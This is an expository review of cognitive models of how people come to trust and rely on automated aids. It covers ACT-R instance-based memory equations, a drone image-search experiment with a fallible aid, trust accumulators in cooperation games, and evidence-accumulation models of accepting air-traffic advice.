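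In *Instance-Based Cognitive Models of Decision-Making*, Gonzalez and Lebiere report that the best-fitting version of the ACT-R model had an r² of 0.90 with human performance over the 18 games. This is modest evidence for the model, because many learning models produce a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. They warn that modellers have often adjusted their models afterwards to reproduce the data, and they argue for predictions made in advance. The first instance-based model of reliance on automation came closer to this standard because it kept ACT-R's default parameter values.

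### From stored episodes to a choice

That model, from Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues' *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (2020), simulates an operator who repeatedly chooses between an automated aid and a slower alternative. Each stored episode contains the cues on display, the aid the operator chose, whether it was right, and how long the task took.

Every episode has an activation, which represents how available it is in memory:

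Aᵢ = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the j-th occurrence of episode i, and d is the decay rate. With d at 0.5, an occurrence adds 1 to the sum after one trial, 1/2 after four, 1/3 after nine and 1/10 after 100. Forgetting is therefore quick at first and then very slow. Each repeat of the episode adds another term to the sum, so repetition strengthens the memory.

The model then compares each episode with the present situation:

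Mᵢ = Aᵢ + MP × Σₖ Simₖ

Simₖ is the similarity on cue k. It is 0 when the two values are identical and falls in a straight line to −1 when they are as different as possible. MP, the mismatch penalty, sets how much a difference matters. The match score M determines the weight of each episode:

Pᵢ = e^(Mᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(Mₖ/τ)

This is the formula for ACT-R's choice between rules, with match scores in place of utilities. When the temperature, τ, is low, the operator in effect recalls a single episode, but as τ rises, all the episodes come to count about equally.

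Blending turns the weighted episodes into one expected outcome. Blaha and colleagues define the result as the value V that minimises Σᵢ Pᵢ × Sim(V, vᵢ)², where vᵢ is the outcome of episode i. With straight-line similarity this amounts to minimising Σᵢ Pᵢ(V − vᵢ)². Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that the weights add up to 1, gives an ordinary weighted average:

V = Σᵢ Pᵢvᵢ

The model does this once for each aid, chooses the aid with the better expected outcome, carries out the task and stores what happened as a new episode.

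| Parameter | What it sets | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| d | How quickly memories fade | 0.5 |
| s | Size of the noise in activation | 0.25 |
| MP | How much a difference in cues matters | 1.0 |

In *Instance-based Learning*, Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez (2010) set the temperature, τ, at √2 times the noise. The calculations below use the same relation, which makes τ about 0.354, and leave the noise out of activation.

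These values make the model fairly insensitive to differences between situations. For example, if the only cue is the age of some data, from 1 to 36 hours, a memory that is 35 hours off still has about a seventeenth of the weight of an equally active memory that matches exactly. A memory that is one hour off has 92% of that weight. There is also only limited support for the assumption that similarity falls in a straight line as the difference grows. Gonzalez (2023), in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, counts the recognition of similar situations among the least developed parts of the theory.

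The decay equation is useful for studying automation because only the relative ages of the episodes matter. If every interval doubles, each term in the sum shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the model calculates the weights. An operator who has seen two successes and then a failure at equal intervals will therefore have the same expectation whether the trials last 12 seconds or six minutes. Lee and Moray's coefficients and EDFT's growth-decay rate lack this property.

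### A failure that fades

Suppose the automation failed one trial ago and succeeded four and nine trials ago, all under conditions similar to the present ones. A success has the value 1 and a failure 0, so the blended value is the expected chance of success.

If memory holds the three episodes separately, their activations are 0 for the failure, −0.69 for the later success and −1.10 for the earlier one. Dividing these by 0.354 and taking exponentials gives relative weights of 1, 0.141 and 0.045. The expected chance of success is (0.141 + 0.045)/1.186, or 0.16, although the automation has worked two of the three times.

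If the two successes are identical episodes, they merge into one memory with an activation of ln(1/2 + 1/3), or −0.18. Its relative weight is 0.597, and the expected chance of success is 0.597/1.597, or 0.37.

If the operator then avoids the automation for a while and learns nothing new about it, the differences in the three episodes' ages matter less as the episodes grow older.

| Further trials without use | Successes stored separately | Successes merged |
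|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Very many | 0.67 | 0.88 |

After 20 trials the merged estimate has risen from 0.37 to 0.84, because the failure is no longer recent and the successes still outnumber it. With simple updating, trust would stay at the level it fell to after the failure.

In the memory model, an operator's opinion of the machine drifts towards their whole record with it, whereas in EDFT it drifts back to their first impression. The memory model therefore predicts that someone who began with a poor opinion and then had a long run of successes would recover trust after a failure, while EDFT predicts a return to distrust.

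A published example contains a recovery of this kind. Lejarraga and colleagues trace ten simulated choices between a sure $3 and a gamble that pays $4 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing. On the third choice the model takes the gamble and gets nothing, and its expectation for the gamble drops to $0.94. It takes the sure $3 next. By the fifth choice the expectation for the gamble is $11.92, without any new result from it, and the model gambles again. (The figure can exceed $4 because the model starts with an imaginary payoff of $30 for each option, and random noise in activation had briefly made that memory prominent. Noise therefore accounts for part of the recovery.)

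The same equations can produce inertia of trust, in which a failure counts for less when the operator has more successes to recall. If a machine succeeds five times in a row and then fails, the expected chance of success on the next trial is 0.48 with separate memories and 0.94 with merged ones. If it fails after 100 successes in a row, the figures are 0.62 and more than 0.99. A delta rule with a rate of 0.3 lowers full trust to 0.70 after either run of successes. The inertia needs no extra parameter, but its size depends heavily on whether repeated episodes merge, which depends on what the modeller includes in an episode. For example, two successful searches of 3.1 and 3.4 seconds are one memory if the model records only success, but two if it also records the time.

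The predictions also depend on the parameters. When Lejarraga and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices between gambles, they got 5 for decay and 1.5 for noise, far from ACT-R's defaults. With those values, and again without noise in activation, the merged estimate in the example starts at 0.04 and reaches only 0.46 after 20 trials away, so an operator who wanted better than even odds would not have returned by then. The theory therefore implies recovery through forgetting, but it does not determine how long recovery takes.

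### Choosing between a fast aid and a perfect one

Blaha and colleagues modelled an experiment from 2019 in which 16 people searched aerial images for a target, as if through a drone's camera. On every trial they first chose one of two aids. The automated aid showed an arrow immediately, but it pointed to the target on only 70% of trials and to a random place on the others. The other, called the Commander, represented a human colleague. Its arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear.

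Participants could follow the arrow or search on their own. If they followed a wrong arrow from the automated aid, the arrow vanished when they reached the false location, and they could then call the Commander. The slowest searches happened this way. Because the main alternative to the automation was another aid, the choice depended more on expected search time than on self-confidence as the earlier models defined it.

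Before choosing, participants saw cues to whether the automated aid would work. It failed whenever only one sensor had detected the target or the data were more than 24 hours old. Each person worked with four displays, in random order:

- the age of the data, in words
- the number of sensors, in words
- both, in words
- both, as a graphic in which each circle stood for a sensor and brighter circles meant newer data

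Each person completed 143 trials with each of the four displays, or 572 in total. The two displays with both cues gave complete information. With only one cue, a warning was still always correct, but the aid sometimes failed without a warning. For example, the data might be 10 hours old, and the aid might fail because they came from a single sensor.

The simulated operator estimates the search time for each aid from past episodes with similar cues and picks the faster one. If it picks the automated aid, it then estimates whether the arrow will be right, and follows the arrow if so. The model has no variable for trust.

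### The three starting episodes

A memory model can't choose until it has something to remember. Blaha and colleagues gave theirs three invented episodes at the start:

| Sensors | Age of data | Aid | Result | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 hour | Automated | Right | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 36 hours | Automated | Wrong | 15 seconds |
| 2 | Medium | Commander | Right | 8 seconds |

They argue that people could have formed such memories from the instructions or a short practice, and participants had both. But the episodes already contain much of the answer. On the first trial with the display that shows only the number of sensors, if the three memories are equally active, the Commander's expected time is 8 seconds. For the automated aid, the model blends 3 and 15 seconds according to how closely each episode matches, which gives 3.7 seconds with three sensors, 9.0 with two and 14.3 with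 one. So it picks the automated aid for three sensors and the Commander for one. Both choices are correct, apart from the occasional failure that old data cause, so the model only has the two-sensor case left to learn.

When the display shows only the data's age, the same calculation leads the model to choose the automated aid for data up to 16 hours old. The true limit is 24 hours, so the model's first choice already follows the rule for 28 of the 36 possible ages.

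These episodes lose influence as real ones accumulate, and the model has plenty of chances to correct them over 143 trials. But its early choices determine which episodes it collects. Lejarraga and colleagues used a more neutral start, giving both options an imaginary $30 payoff. This was more than either could actually pay, so it made the model likely to try both without indicating which was better. Starting the search model with an equally optimistic time for both aids, whatever the cues, would show how much the simulated operators learn for themselves.

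The three search times also determine when the operator in the recall example would use the automated aid. If p is the chance that the aid is right, its expected time is 3p + 15(1 − p) seconds, which is less than the Commander's 8 seconds when p is above 0.58. The operator would call the Commander straight after the failure and return to the aid after two trials away if memories are merged, or after 18 if they are separate.

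### Positive and negative predictive power

Blaha and colleagues measured how well people and the model matched their choices to the aid's actual reliability. Positive predictive power is the share of choices of the automated aid that were appropriate:

PPP = (automated aid chosen and right) / (all choices of the automated aid)

Negative predictive power is the corresponding share for choices of the Commander:

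NPP = (Commander chosen when the automated aid would have been wrong) / (all choices of the Commander)

Both would be 1 for someone who always chose correctly. Someone who ignored the cues would have a PPP of about 0.70 and an NPP of about 0.30, because the automated aid is right 70% of the time however people choose. A PPP of 0.77 is therefore only slightly higher than that of someone who ignored the cues, while an NPP of 0.77 would show that the person was using the cues well.

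Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, give the model's averages:

| Display | Automated aid chosen | PPP | NPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 72% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Number only | 67% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Both cues, words or graphic | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The model's PPP was close to the human average with all four displays, and so was its NPP with both cues. These are good results for a model with default parameters, but the model and people shared a weakness. With both cues on display, nobody needed to choose the automated aid on a trial when it would fail. Yet the model chose the aid on 82% of trials with a PPP of 0.82, so it made this mistake on about 15 trials in every 100, half of all the trials on which the aid was wrong. People with similar scores must have made about as many of these mistakes.

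The way the model generalises may explain some of them. Data are safe at 24 hours old but not at 25, yet the model treats the two ages as nearly the same, so successes on one side of the limit raise its estimates for the other. An operator who had worked out the rule would not have this difficulty.

### Where the model missed

With a single cue, people's NPP was clearly higher than the model's, and people did best when they saw only the number of sensors. The model called the Commander too often when the automated aid would have been right. With the age display, for instance, it called the Commander on about 28 of every 100 trials, and the aid would have been right on roughly 15 of those.

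Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned from one display to the next. The model could not do this because it stored episodes from different displays in forms it could not compare. Their explanation is plausible, since each person used all four displays. One could test it by comparing participants who used the single-cue displays first, and so had nothing to carry over, with those who used them last.

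The recall example suggests another cause. When only one cue is displayed, the automated aid sometimes fails even though that cue looks good. Because the failure is recent, it dominates the memories of similar situations, and the model calls the Commander on the next few trials that look good. When both cues are displayed, the aid fails only when a cue gives a warning, so failures affect the estimates for good cues less. People may react less strongly than the model to one surprising failure, or they may follow a rule. Anyone who called the Commander only when the visible cue gave a warning would have had an NPP of 1 with either single-cue display, because those warnings were never false.

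The second decision, whether to follow the automated aid's arrow, is less informative. People's NPP was about 0.25, so three-quarters of the arrows they ignored were correct. The model's NPP was 0.28 to 0.30. Its PPP at this stage was 0.60 to 0.72, and it would have done better by following every arrow it had requested, since 77 to 82% of them were right. Blaha and colleagues describe the match between the model and people at this stage as qualitative. They think people differed in strategy, which would explain why individual scores varied so much.

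### Estimated and actual reliability

After each display, participants estimated how often the automated aid had been correct. Blaha and colleagues obtained a comparable figure from the model by blending its memories without specifying any cues. Lebiere and colleagues give the averages, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Display | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 75% (14) | 77% (6) |
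| Number only | 74% (12) | 80% (16) |
| Both, in words | 82% (11) | 80% (6) |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% (15) | 81% (7) |

All eight figures are above the true 70%. With 16 people, the standard error of each human average is about three or four percentage points, so the overestimates are clear for the displays with both cues and uncertain for the other two. The model matches the overall level of people's estimates well, but the differences between displays less well. People's estimates were about 6.5 points higher with both cues than with one, compared with 2 points for the model.

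Blaha and colleagues connect the overestimates with earlier work in which instance-based models reproduced human biases. The overestimates may simply reflect a favourable sample. An operator who avoids the automated aid when the cues are bad sees it mainly under good conditions, where it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The success rate the model encountered was its PPP, 77 to 82%, and its estimates were within two points of that with every display.

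A simple delta rule for updating trust would also produce average trust of about 77 to 82% if it made the same choices as the memory model and changed trust only after the automated aid was used. The reliability estimates are therefore consistent with the memory model but don't favour it over the delta rule. They do count against a version of the memory model in which all successes merge into one memory and all failures into another. After long experience of an aid that was right 70% of the time, that version would produce an estimate of about 92%, higher than any of the human averages.

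### A model without a rival

Blaha and colleagues did not fit any other model to the same data. Plain trust updating would be too weak a comparison, because it ignores the cues and could not explain why people called the Commander on some trials and not on others. A fairer comparison would be a model that keeps a separate trust value for each number of sensors, or for each range of ages, and updates each one by a delta rule. Such a model could also learn when to expect failure, but it would have to learn about every range from scratch, whereas the memory model generalises from similar cases. The two should differ most in the early trials and for unfamiliar combinations of cues.

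Gonzalez's *Cognitive Models of Training Principles and the Instance-Based Learning Tool* describes this kind of comparison for a different task, in which people looked for enemy targets on a simulated radar screen. One ACT-R model recalled instances, and the other learned the values of four strategies from reward, as ACT-R models of switching between control modes do. The typical error in response times during training was 69 milliseconds for the instance model and 163 for the strategy model. Much of the difference arose because memories become quicker to retrieve with use, while the time for each rule is fixed. The result supports recall as an account of how people get faster, but it doesn't address how they decide whether to rely on a machine.

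Lejarraga and colleagues provide a stronger test of how well the model predicts choices. They fitted its two parameters to 60 problems from a tournament in which researchers competed to predict people's repeated choices between a safe and a risky option, then predicted choices in 60 new problems. Their model was more accurate than every model entered in the repeated-choice part of the tournament. People saw only the outcomes of the options they chose, just as an operator may see how well automation performs only when using it.

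The search experiment can't show expectations changing during a period without use, which is the effect that most clearly separates memory from simple updating. The model chose the automated aid on at least two-thirds of trials with every display, so long gaps would have been rare. A test would need people who stop using an aid after a failure. It would hide the aid's performance from them for periods of different lengths, then offer them the aid again. If forgetting matters, more people should accept the aid after a longer gap. The search experiment's 16 participants would also be few for such a study, because people probably differ in how fast they forget and each person can react to a first failure only once.

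## What the memory models predict, and whether they need a separate quantity for trust

After fitting the memory model to the image-search experiment, Lebiere and colleagues used it to predict behaviour in conditions the experiment had not included. They ran 20 simulated users in each condition, in blocks of 143 trials, and changed either when the aids failed or which cues the display showed. They offer the results as hypotheses for experiments with people. Their practical concern was sabotage, because an attacker who can make an aid fail only a limited number of times would want to know when failures damage trust most.

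### Failures early and late

In the original task, the automated aid was right on 70% of trials, and the slower alternative, the Commander, was always right. In one simulation, Lebiere and colleagues made a random tenth of the aid's correct answers wrong, which lowered its reliability to about 63%. In two others, they put the extra failures in the first or the middle third of the block and tripled their rate. Overall reliability stayed at 63%, but the aid was right only 49% of the time during that third, which lasted about 48 trials.

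The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the Commander.

| Change | Age of data only | Number of sensors only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Automated aid fails more, spread out | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Automated aid fails more in the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Automated aid fails less in the first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander fails in the first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

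Putting the extra failures in the first third reduced choices of the automated aid by another 7 to 9 percentage points, compared with spreading them out. Putting them in the middle third made little difference. Lebiere and colleagues conclude that early failures do more harm because the user has not yet built up any trust, and that bunching failures together has little effect in itself.

In the model, "not yet built up any trust" means that the user has few memories. Suppose a user tries the automated aid on every trial, ignores the cues, and merges all successes into one memory and all failures into another. With the default parameters, the user's expected chance of success is 0.47 after an early run of failures. After a run in the middle it is 0.65, because memory also holds 48 trials at the normal 70% success rate. The aid is the faster choice only when the chance of success is above 0.58,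 so a user who met the failures early would turn to the Commander, while one who met them in the middle would not. Time away from the aid would do little to raise the first user's expectation, because that user's whole record with it is poor.

This explanation depends on merging episodes. If every episode stays separate, recent episodes dominate and the two figures are 0.49 and 0.50. A difference between the runs can also arise without memory for episodes. A running average of all outcomes gives 49% after the early run and about 60% after the middle one. This is simple trust updating with a learning rate that shrinks as experience grows. Simple updating with a fixed rate of 0.3 gives nearly the same trust after either run, because it gives almost no weight to anything more than ten trials old.

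Early failures also have more time to affect use. A run of failures in the first third of the block leaves two-thirds of it in which the user may avoid the aid, while a run in the middle third leaves only one-third. The published percentages are averages over the whole block, so this could explain part of the difference. Comparing use over the same number of trials after each run would remove the problem.

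Lebiere and colleagues report inconsistent results for how the early failures affected the aid's estimated reliability. They write that the estimates fell significantly with every display, but their table gives estimates of 81 to 83% with the early failures and 77 to 81% without them, and none of the four displays has a lower estimate with the failures. The table is plausible because the model estimated reliability at the end of the block, after about 95 trials at normal reliability. If the table is right, the estimates had recovered by then, and the early failures may have reduced use of the aid only temporarily.

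Research on trust more generally gives the prediction some support. *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* (Juvina, Collins and colleagues, 2019) lists the greater effect of early breaches among the phenomena that a theory of trust should explain. An experiment on automation would need to track people's opinions closely while reliability changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes a series of experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues with roughly this design, in which participants estimated the automation's reliability after every experience of it and that reliability changed along the way. Testing the timing prediction would also require keeping the number of failures the same while varying when they occurred.

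### Moving between displays

The 2020 version of the model could not compare episodes from different displays. In the 2021 simulations, all episodes went into the same memory, so users kept their earlier experience when they changed displays. Episodes from the old display outnumber those from the new one at first, but they fade as recent episodes from the new display accumulate, so the user's choices change gradually after the switch.

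Earlier experience with one cue hurt users when they moved to two. On trials when the automated aid was going to fail, they chose it almost 60% of the time, compared with about half the time for users who had not changed displays. The effect was larger for users whose first cue was the age of the data than for those whose first cue was the number of sensors.

Users who moved from two cues to one relied on the automated aid more, on 85% of trials instead of 72% with the age display and on 82% instead of 67% with the number display. Negative predictive power, the share of calls to the Commander that came when the aid would have failed, rose from about 0.47 to 0.65 and from about 0.49 to 0.74, respectively. Lebiere and colleagues count this as a benefit of training on the fuller display. By the same figures, though, these users also chose the aid on about three more of its failures per 100 trials.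 Their scores improved because they made roughly ten fewer unnecessary calls to the Commander.

Carrying over experience moves the model's scores towards people's, which supports Blaha and colleagues' explanation of why the model matched people poorly on single-cue displays. The support is partial because participants saw the displays in random order, so many would have seen a single-cue display first.

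Lebiere and colleagues also extended the second display to three blocks, and negative predictive power for users who had moved from one cue to two rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The researchers attribute the gain to training on one display before moving to another, but these users had four blocks of experience and the baseline users had one. Simulating users who spent all four blocks with the same display would show how much of the gain came from ordinary practice.

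An experiment with human participants also gives a reason to measure trust and performance separately. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people made correct decisions about a quarter faster with a highly transparent display than with a moderately transparent one, but did not trust the automation more. They did trust it more when it was more reliable. The experiment did not examine what happens when people switch from one display to another.

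### Reliance without a trust variable

Blaha and colleagues deliberately left trust out of their model. They regard trust as an attitude, separate from the mechanisms that produce a decision, and treat reliance as its outward sign. In their view, people learn when to rely on automation the same way they learn anything else from experience. The model's estimate of overall reliability does not affect its next choice.

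The main argument for this approach is that a single set of memory equations, with default parameters, produced both choices and reliability estimates fairly close to people's. The approach can also explain why trust and reliance sometimes differ. In the simulation with early failures, users chose the automated aid less over the whole block, but according to the table they rated it as highly as ever at the end.

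Blaha and colleagues suggest that experience might affect trust so strongly that a model can ignore culture, organisations and differences between people. They acknowledge that their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it was designed to keep such influences out. An estimate of accuracy is also narrower than trust as Lee and See define it. Someone may think an aid is right 80% of the time and trust it with a practice search but not with a rescue.

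### Trust that changes what a player wants

Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez (2015), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction*, added a trust mechanism to ACT-R. Lebiere also worked on models without one, but those were built for different tasks. The 2015 model plays two games, Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In both games, a player gains the most from a round by defecting while the other cooperates. Over many rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair does best if both players always cooperate. In Chicken, where mutual defection is especially harmful to both players, a pair does best by taking turns to defect.

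Pairs of people took turns more often in Chicken after playing Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperated more in Prisoner's Dilemma after playing Chicken. The best pattern of play differs between the games, so players could not have done this by repeating what had worked in the first game. Juvina and colleagues proposed that the players carried over their trust in each other.

The model uses memories of earlier rounds to predict the other player's next move, then chooses its own move by utility learning. It also keeps two running totals, or accumulators, which start at zero. One represents trust, and the other, trust-invest, represents the player's need to establish trust.

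| Result of the round | Trust | Trust-invest |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Rises | No change |
| Only the other player cooperates | Rises | No change |
| Both defect | Falls | Rises |
| Only the model cooperates | Falls | Falls |

The accumulators determine what the model finds rewarding:

- If trust is above zero, the reward is the two players' joint payoff minus the other player's previous payoff.
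- If only trust-invest is above zero, the reward is the other player's payoff.
- If neither is above zero, the reward is the model's own payoff minus the other player's.

Suppose trust and trust-invest change by one point at a time and the model acts on a new reward immediately. Both players defect in the first round, which puts trust at −1 and trust-invest at 1. The model now benefits when the other player does, so it cooperates. The other player defects again, trust falls to −2 and trust-invest to 0, and the model returns to defecting. Another round of mutual defection puts trust at −3 and trust-invest at 1, so the model cooperates again. If the other player also cooperates this time, four rounds of mutual cooperation bring trust above zero.

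Simple trust updating would never produce these attempts, because the other player has done nothing to raise trust. But people make them, and some pairs escape mutual defection as a result.

The model also did well in a follow-up experiment, in which 320 people played against programmed opponents that they believed were human. Its predictions, published beforehand, correlated at 0.66 with the pattern of play across 16 conditions. Without trust-invest, the correlation fell to 0.61. Five versions with a single fixed reward also did worse than the full model. This is good evidence that people's goals changed during the games, but it does not establish that trust changed them, because the five fixed-reward versions did not test any other cause of change.

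### Partners who are not always available

The 2019 theory extended the model to machines and added the prediction that trust decays when a person receives no evidence either way. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, tested this with 44 people in an investment game. In each of 120 rounds, a player divided 40 points between themselves and three programmed partners. Half the players were told that the partners were people, and half that they were computer algorithms.

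Each partner received four times what the player sent. For the first 70 rounds, every partner returned three-quarters of this, so the player got back three points for each one sent. After round 70, the partners returned only as much as the player had sent. One partner was available on every round, another on about one round in three, and the last on about one in six.

Collins and Juvina excluded 11 players whose data looked erratic. The remaining players sent more and more to the partner who was always available and less to the other two, although all three were equally generous. After round 70, they sharply reduced what they sent to the always-available partner and briefly sent slightly more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpret this increase as an attempt to build trust with the other two, though it was too small for their main statistical analysis to detect. Whether the partners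 were presented as people or computers made little difference.

They then fitted the model with and without its accumulators. The table gives the correlation with the amounts people sent and, in brackets, the typical error in points.

| Model | Rounds 1–70 | Rounds 71–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accumulators | 0.96 (0.51) | 0.83 (1.05) |
| Trust only | 0.97 (0.79) | 0.61 (1.32) |
| Neither | 0.97 (0.70) | 0.41 (4.37) |

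While the partners behaved consistently, memory and utility learning without a trust mechanism did almost as well as the full model. The full model did better once the partners changed, but Collins and Juvina had adjusted its accumulators to fit the same data, which gave it an advantage. In the image-search experiment, the automated aid's reliability never changed, so Blaha and colleagues' success there does not rule out a need for trust elsewhere.

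The game's payoffs could also explain the apparent decay of trust more simply. A point sent to an absent partner came back unchanged, so in the first 70 rounds a point was worth 3 on average if sent to the partner who was always there, about 1.7 if sent to the partner available on one round in three, and about 1.3 if sent to the third. Even a player who trusted all three equally would do best by sending everything to the partner who was always there. When that partner became less generous, the others were the obvious alternatives until the player discovered that they had changed too.

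The players' trust ratings are harder to explain this way. At the end of the game, players rated the most available partner 3.58 and the other two 2.90 and 2.76. They might have trusted the other two less because they had less evidence about them, as the theory predicts, or because they blamed them for refusing to play.

The two approaches' predictions differ most clearly for someone who has seen an aid succeed every time and then cannot use it for a while. In the memory model, every stored episode is a success, so the expected chance of success stays at 1 however long the gap. The 2019 theory predicts that trust falls during the gap. A clean test would take the aid away without offering a better alternative, and would make clear to participants that the aid did not choose to be absent.

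The case for trust-invest is weaker for most automation than for people. Cooperating with a distrustful player can make that player more cooperative, but relying on a faulty pump doesn't make it more reliable. An operator would try the pump again to find out whether someone has repaired it, and a model could include the value of that information without a separate quantity for trust.

### Train dispatchers and users of AI explanations

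In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022) designed an instance-based learning model of another kind of user, dispatchers who supervise driverless metro trains. They drew on an investigation of Beijing's Yanfang Line. The dispatcher must decide whether an abnormal signal is dangerous, with advice from a system that can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. Each stored episode contains whether the system gave a cue, the possible reward and penalty, whether the dispatcher trusted the advice, and the resulting score.

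This is a model of reliance, because "trust" in it means acting on the advice. It also includes the stakes of each decision, which EDFT omits. The equations are those of the search model, but Dong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how evenly memories count, at 1.0. A recent failure therefore has less influence. In the earlier example of one recent failure and two older successes, stored separately, the expected chance of success rises from 0.16 to 0.45. (Their printed formula for the weights also leaves out similarity, although their text says that similarity matters.)

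Dong and colleagues planned to test the model with professional dispatchers and then build it into the advice system, which could adjust the information it gave according to the dispatcher's estimated trust. The 2022 paper describes the task and the equations but has no human data, so it does not show whether the model predicts reliance.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, modelled how people use explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants saw five attributes of a case, such as the alcohol and sulphate content of a wine, and had to guess how the AI system had classified it. Some also saw how much each attribute had contributed to the decision. In the model, a person recalls earlier cases and predicts the classification that has the most support among them. The weight of a remembered case is:

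S = e^(−αd) × Δt^(−λ)

Here d is how much the remembered case differs from the present one, Δt is the remembered case's age, and α and λ set how much difference and age matter. A case also drops out of memory once its activation, −λ ln(Δt), falls below a threshold. For example, with λ at 0.5 and a threshold of −1.5, the person cannot recall cases more than about 20 time steps old.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues added attention by limiting which attributes count towards d. They based this on a study in which 20 students thought aloud while guessing and usually concentrated on a few of the five attributes. Some always looked at the same attributes, while others looked at whichever ones the explanation marked as important for that case. The search model, by contrast, uses every cue on display. A version with limited attention could represent an operator who notices the number of sensors but overlooks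 the age of the data.

The resulting models matched people's guesses better than standard machine-learning models did. But people were guessing what the AI system would decide, and nobody had to choose whether to accept its decision. A person could predict all of the system's answers and still be right to reject many. A model of reliance would also need the person's own judgement of the wine and a rule for choosing between that judgement and the system's.

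## Response-time models of accepting automated advice, 2021 to 2025

Evidence accumulation models describe how a person combines their own judgement with a machine's advice in a single decision that usually takes a few seconds. As in decision field theory, the person responds when a running total reaches a threshold. Researchers fit these models to every response time as well as to the choices, which they cannot do with EDFT.

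### What timing can separate

Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review models of this kind for driving, air traffic control, ship surveillance and medical images. Besides the threshold, the models have a starting point, which corresponds to the starting bias in decision field theory. The drift rate, or accumulation rate, is how fast evidence builds up towards a response on average. Non-decision time covers seeing the display and pressing the key.

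Choices alone cannot separate the effects of the drift rate, the threshold and the starting point. Suppose three people sample evidence one piece at a time, as in the earlier examples of decision field theory, and each accepts an aid's advice about 70% of the time.

| Person | Samples that favour the advice | Lead needed to accept | Lead needed to reject | Accepts | Mean samples before accepting | Mean samples before rejecting |
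|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, low threshold | 70% | 1 | 1 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker evidence, higher threshold | 60% | 2 | 2 | 69% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| No useful evidence, biased start | 50% | 3 | 7 | 70% | 17 | 30 |

The biased person learns nothing from the evidence and accepts mainly because they started closer to accepting. Their rejections take almost twice as long as their acceptances, whereas the other two people take equally long over both. A model that has to reproduce both fast and slow acceptances and rejections can therefore tell these people apart. Boag and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each problem: a better display for poor information, training for a poor strategy, and a change in the work itself for an overloaded operator.

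### Racing accumulators

The diffusion model, like decision field theory, has a single total, so evidence for one response is equally evidence against the other. The linear ballistic accumulator instead gives each response its own total. The totals rise independently, in straight lines, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response:

response time = (threshold − starting point)/rate + non-decision time

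On each trial, the model draws each accumulator's starting point at random from a fixed range and its rate from a normal distribution, so the same display can produce a correct answer on one trial and a mistake on the next.

With separate accumulators, advice can either speed up the accumulator for the recommended response (excitation) or slow down the accumulator for the opposite response (inhibition). In an invented example, both accumulators have to rise by 4 units. Without advice, the correct one rises by 2 units a second and the wrong one by 1. Advice changes one of these rates by 0.8.

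| Advice | Effect | Correct response reaches threshold | Wrong response reaches threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Right | Excitation | 1.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Right | Inhibition | 2.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Wrong | Excitation | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Wrong | Inhibition | 3.3 s | 4.0 s |

The correct response wins in every row, but random variation reverses a close race more often than a one-sided one. Excitation and inhibition therefore both make people more accurate when the advice is right and less accurate when it is wrong. But excitation speeds up correct responses when the advice is right, whereas inhibition slows them down when the advice is wrong.

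### An aid that was right nine times in ten

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, used this difference to study advice on air traffic. Participants watched two aircraft fly towards a crossing point and had eight seconds to judge whether the pair would conflict. All aircraft flew at the same height, so a conflict meant passing within five nautical miles of each other. The pairs were either clearly in conflict, with a closest approach of at most 1.5 miles, or clearly safe, at 8.5 miles or more.

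Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that labelled each pair as a conflict or a non-conflict. The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten. Each of these failures had a matching trial without the aid, with the same speeds and distances.

| | With the aid | Matched trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
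| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time for correct responses when the aid was right | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Time for correct responses when the aid was wrong | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Wrong advice slowed people's correct responses by nearly half a second, but right advice did not speed people up, which is the pattern that inhibition produces. The fitted model's estimates also supported this explanation. When Strickland and colleagues divided each estimated effect by its standard deviation, they got 9.8 to 13.2 for inhibition but only 2.1 to 2.7 for excitation. (Their manuscript gives identical excitation figures for conflicts and non-conflicts, which may be a copying error.) In simulations with the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice.

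Inhibition cannot bring any accumulator to its threshold, so a person who uses advice only through inhibition still has to look at the aircraft before responding. Strickland and colleagues argue that this protects people from accepting advice blindly. They think the small amount of excitation was probably too weak to trigger a response by itself. One could check this by showing the advice without any aircraft on some trials and seeing whether people respond.

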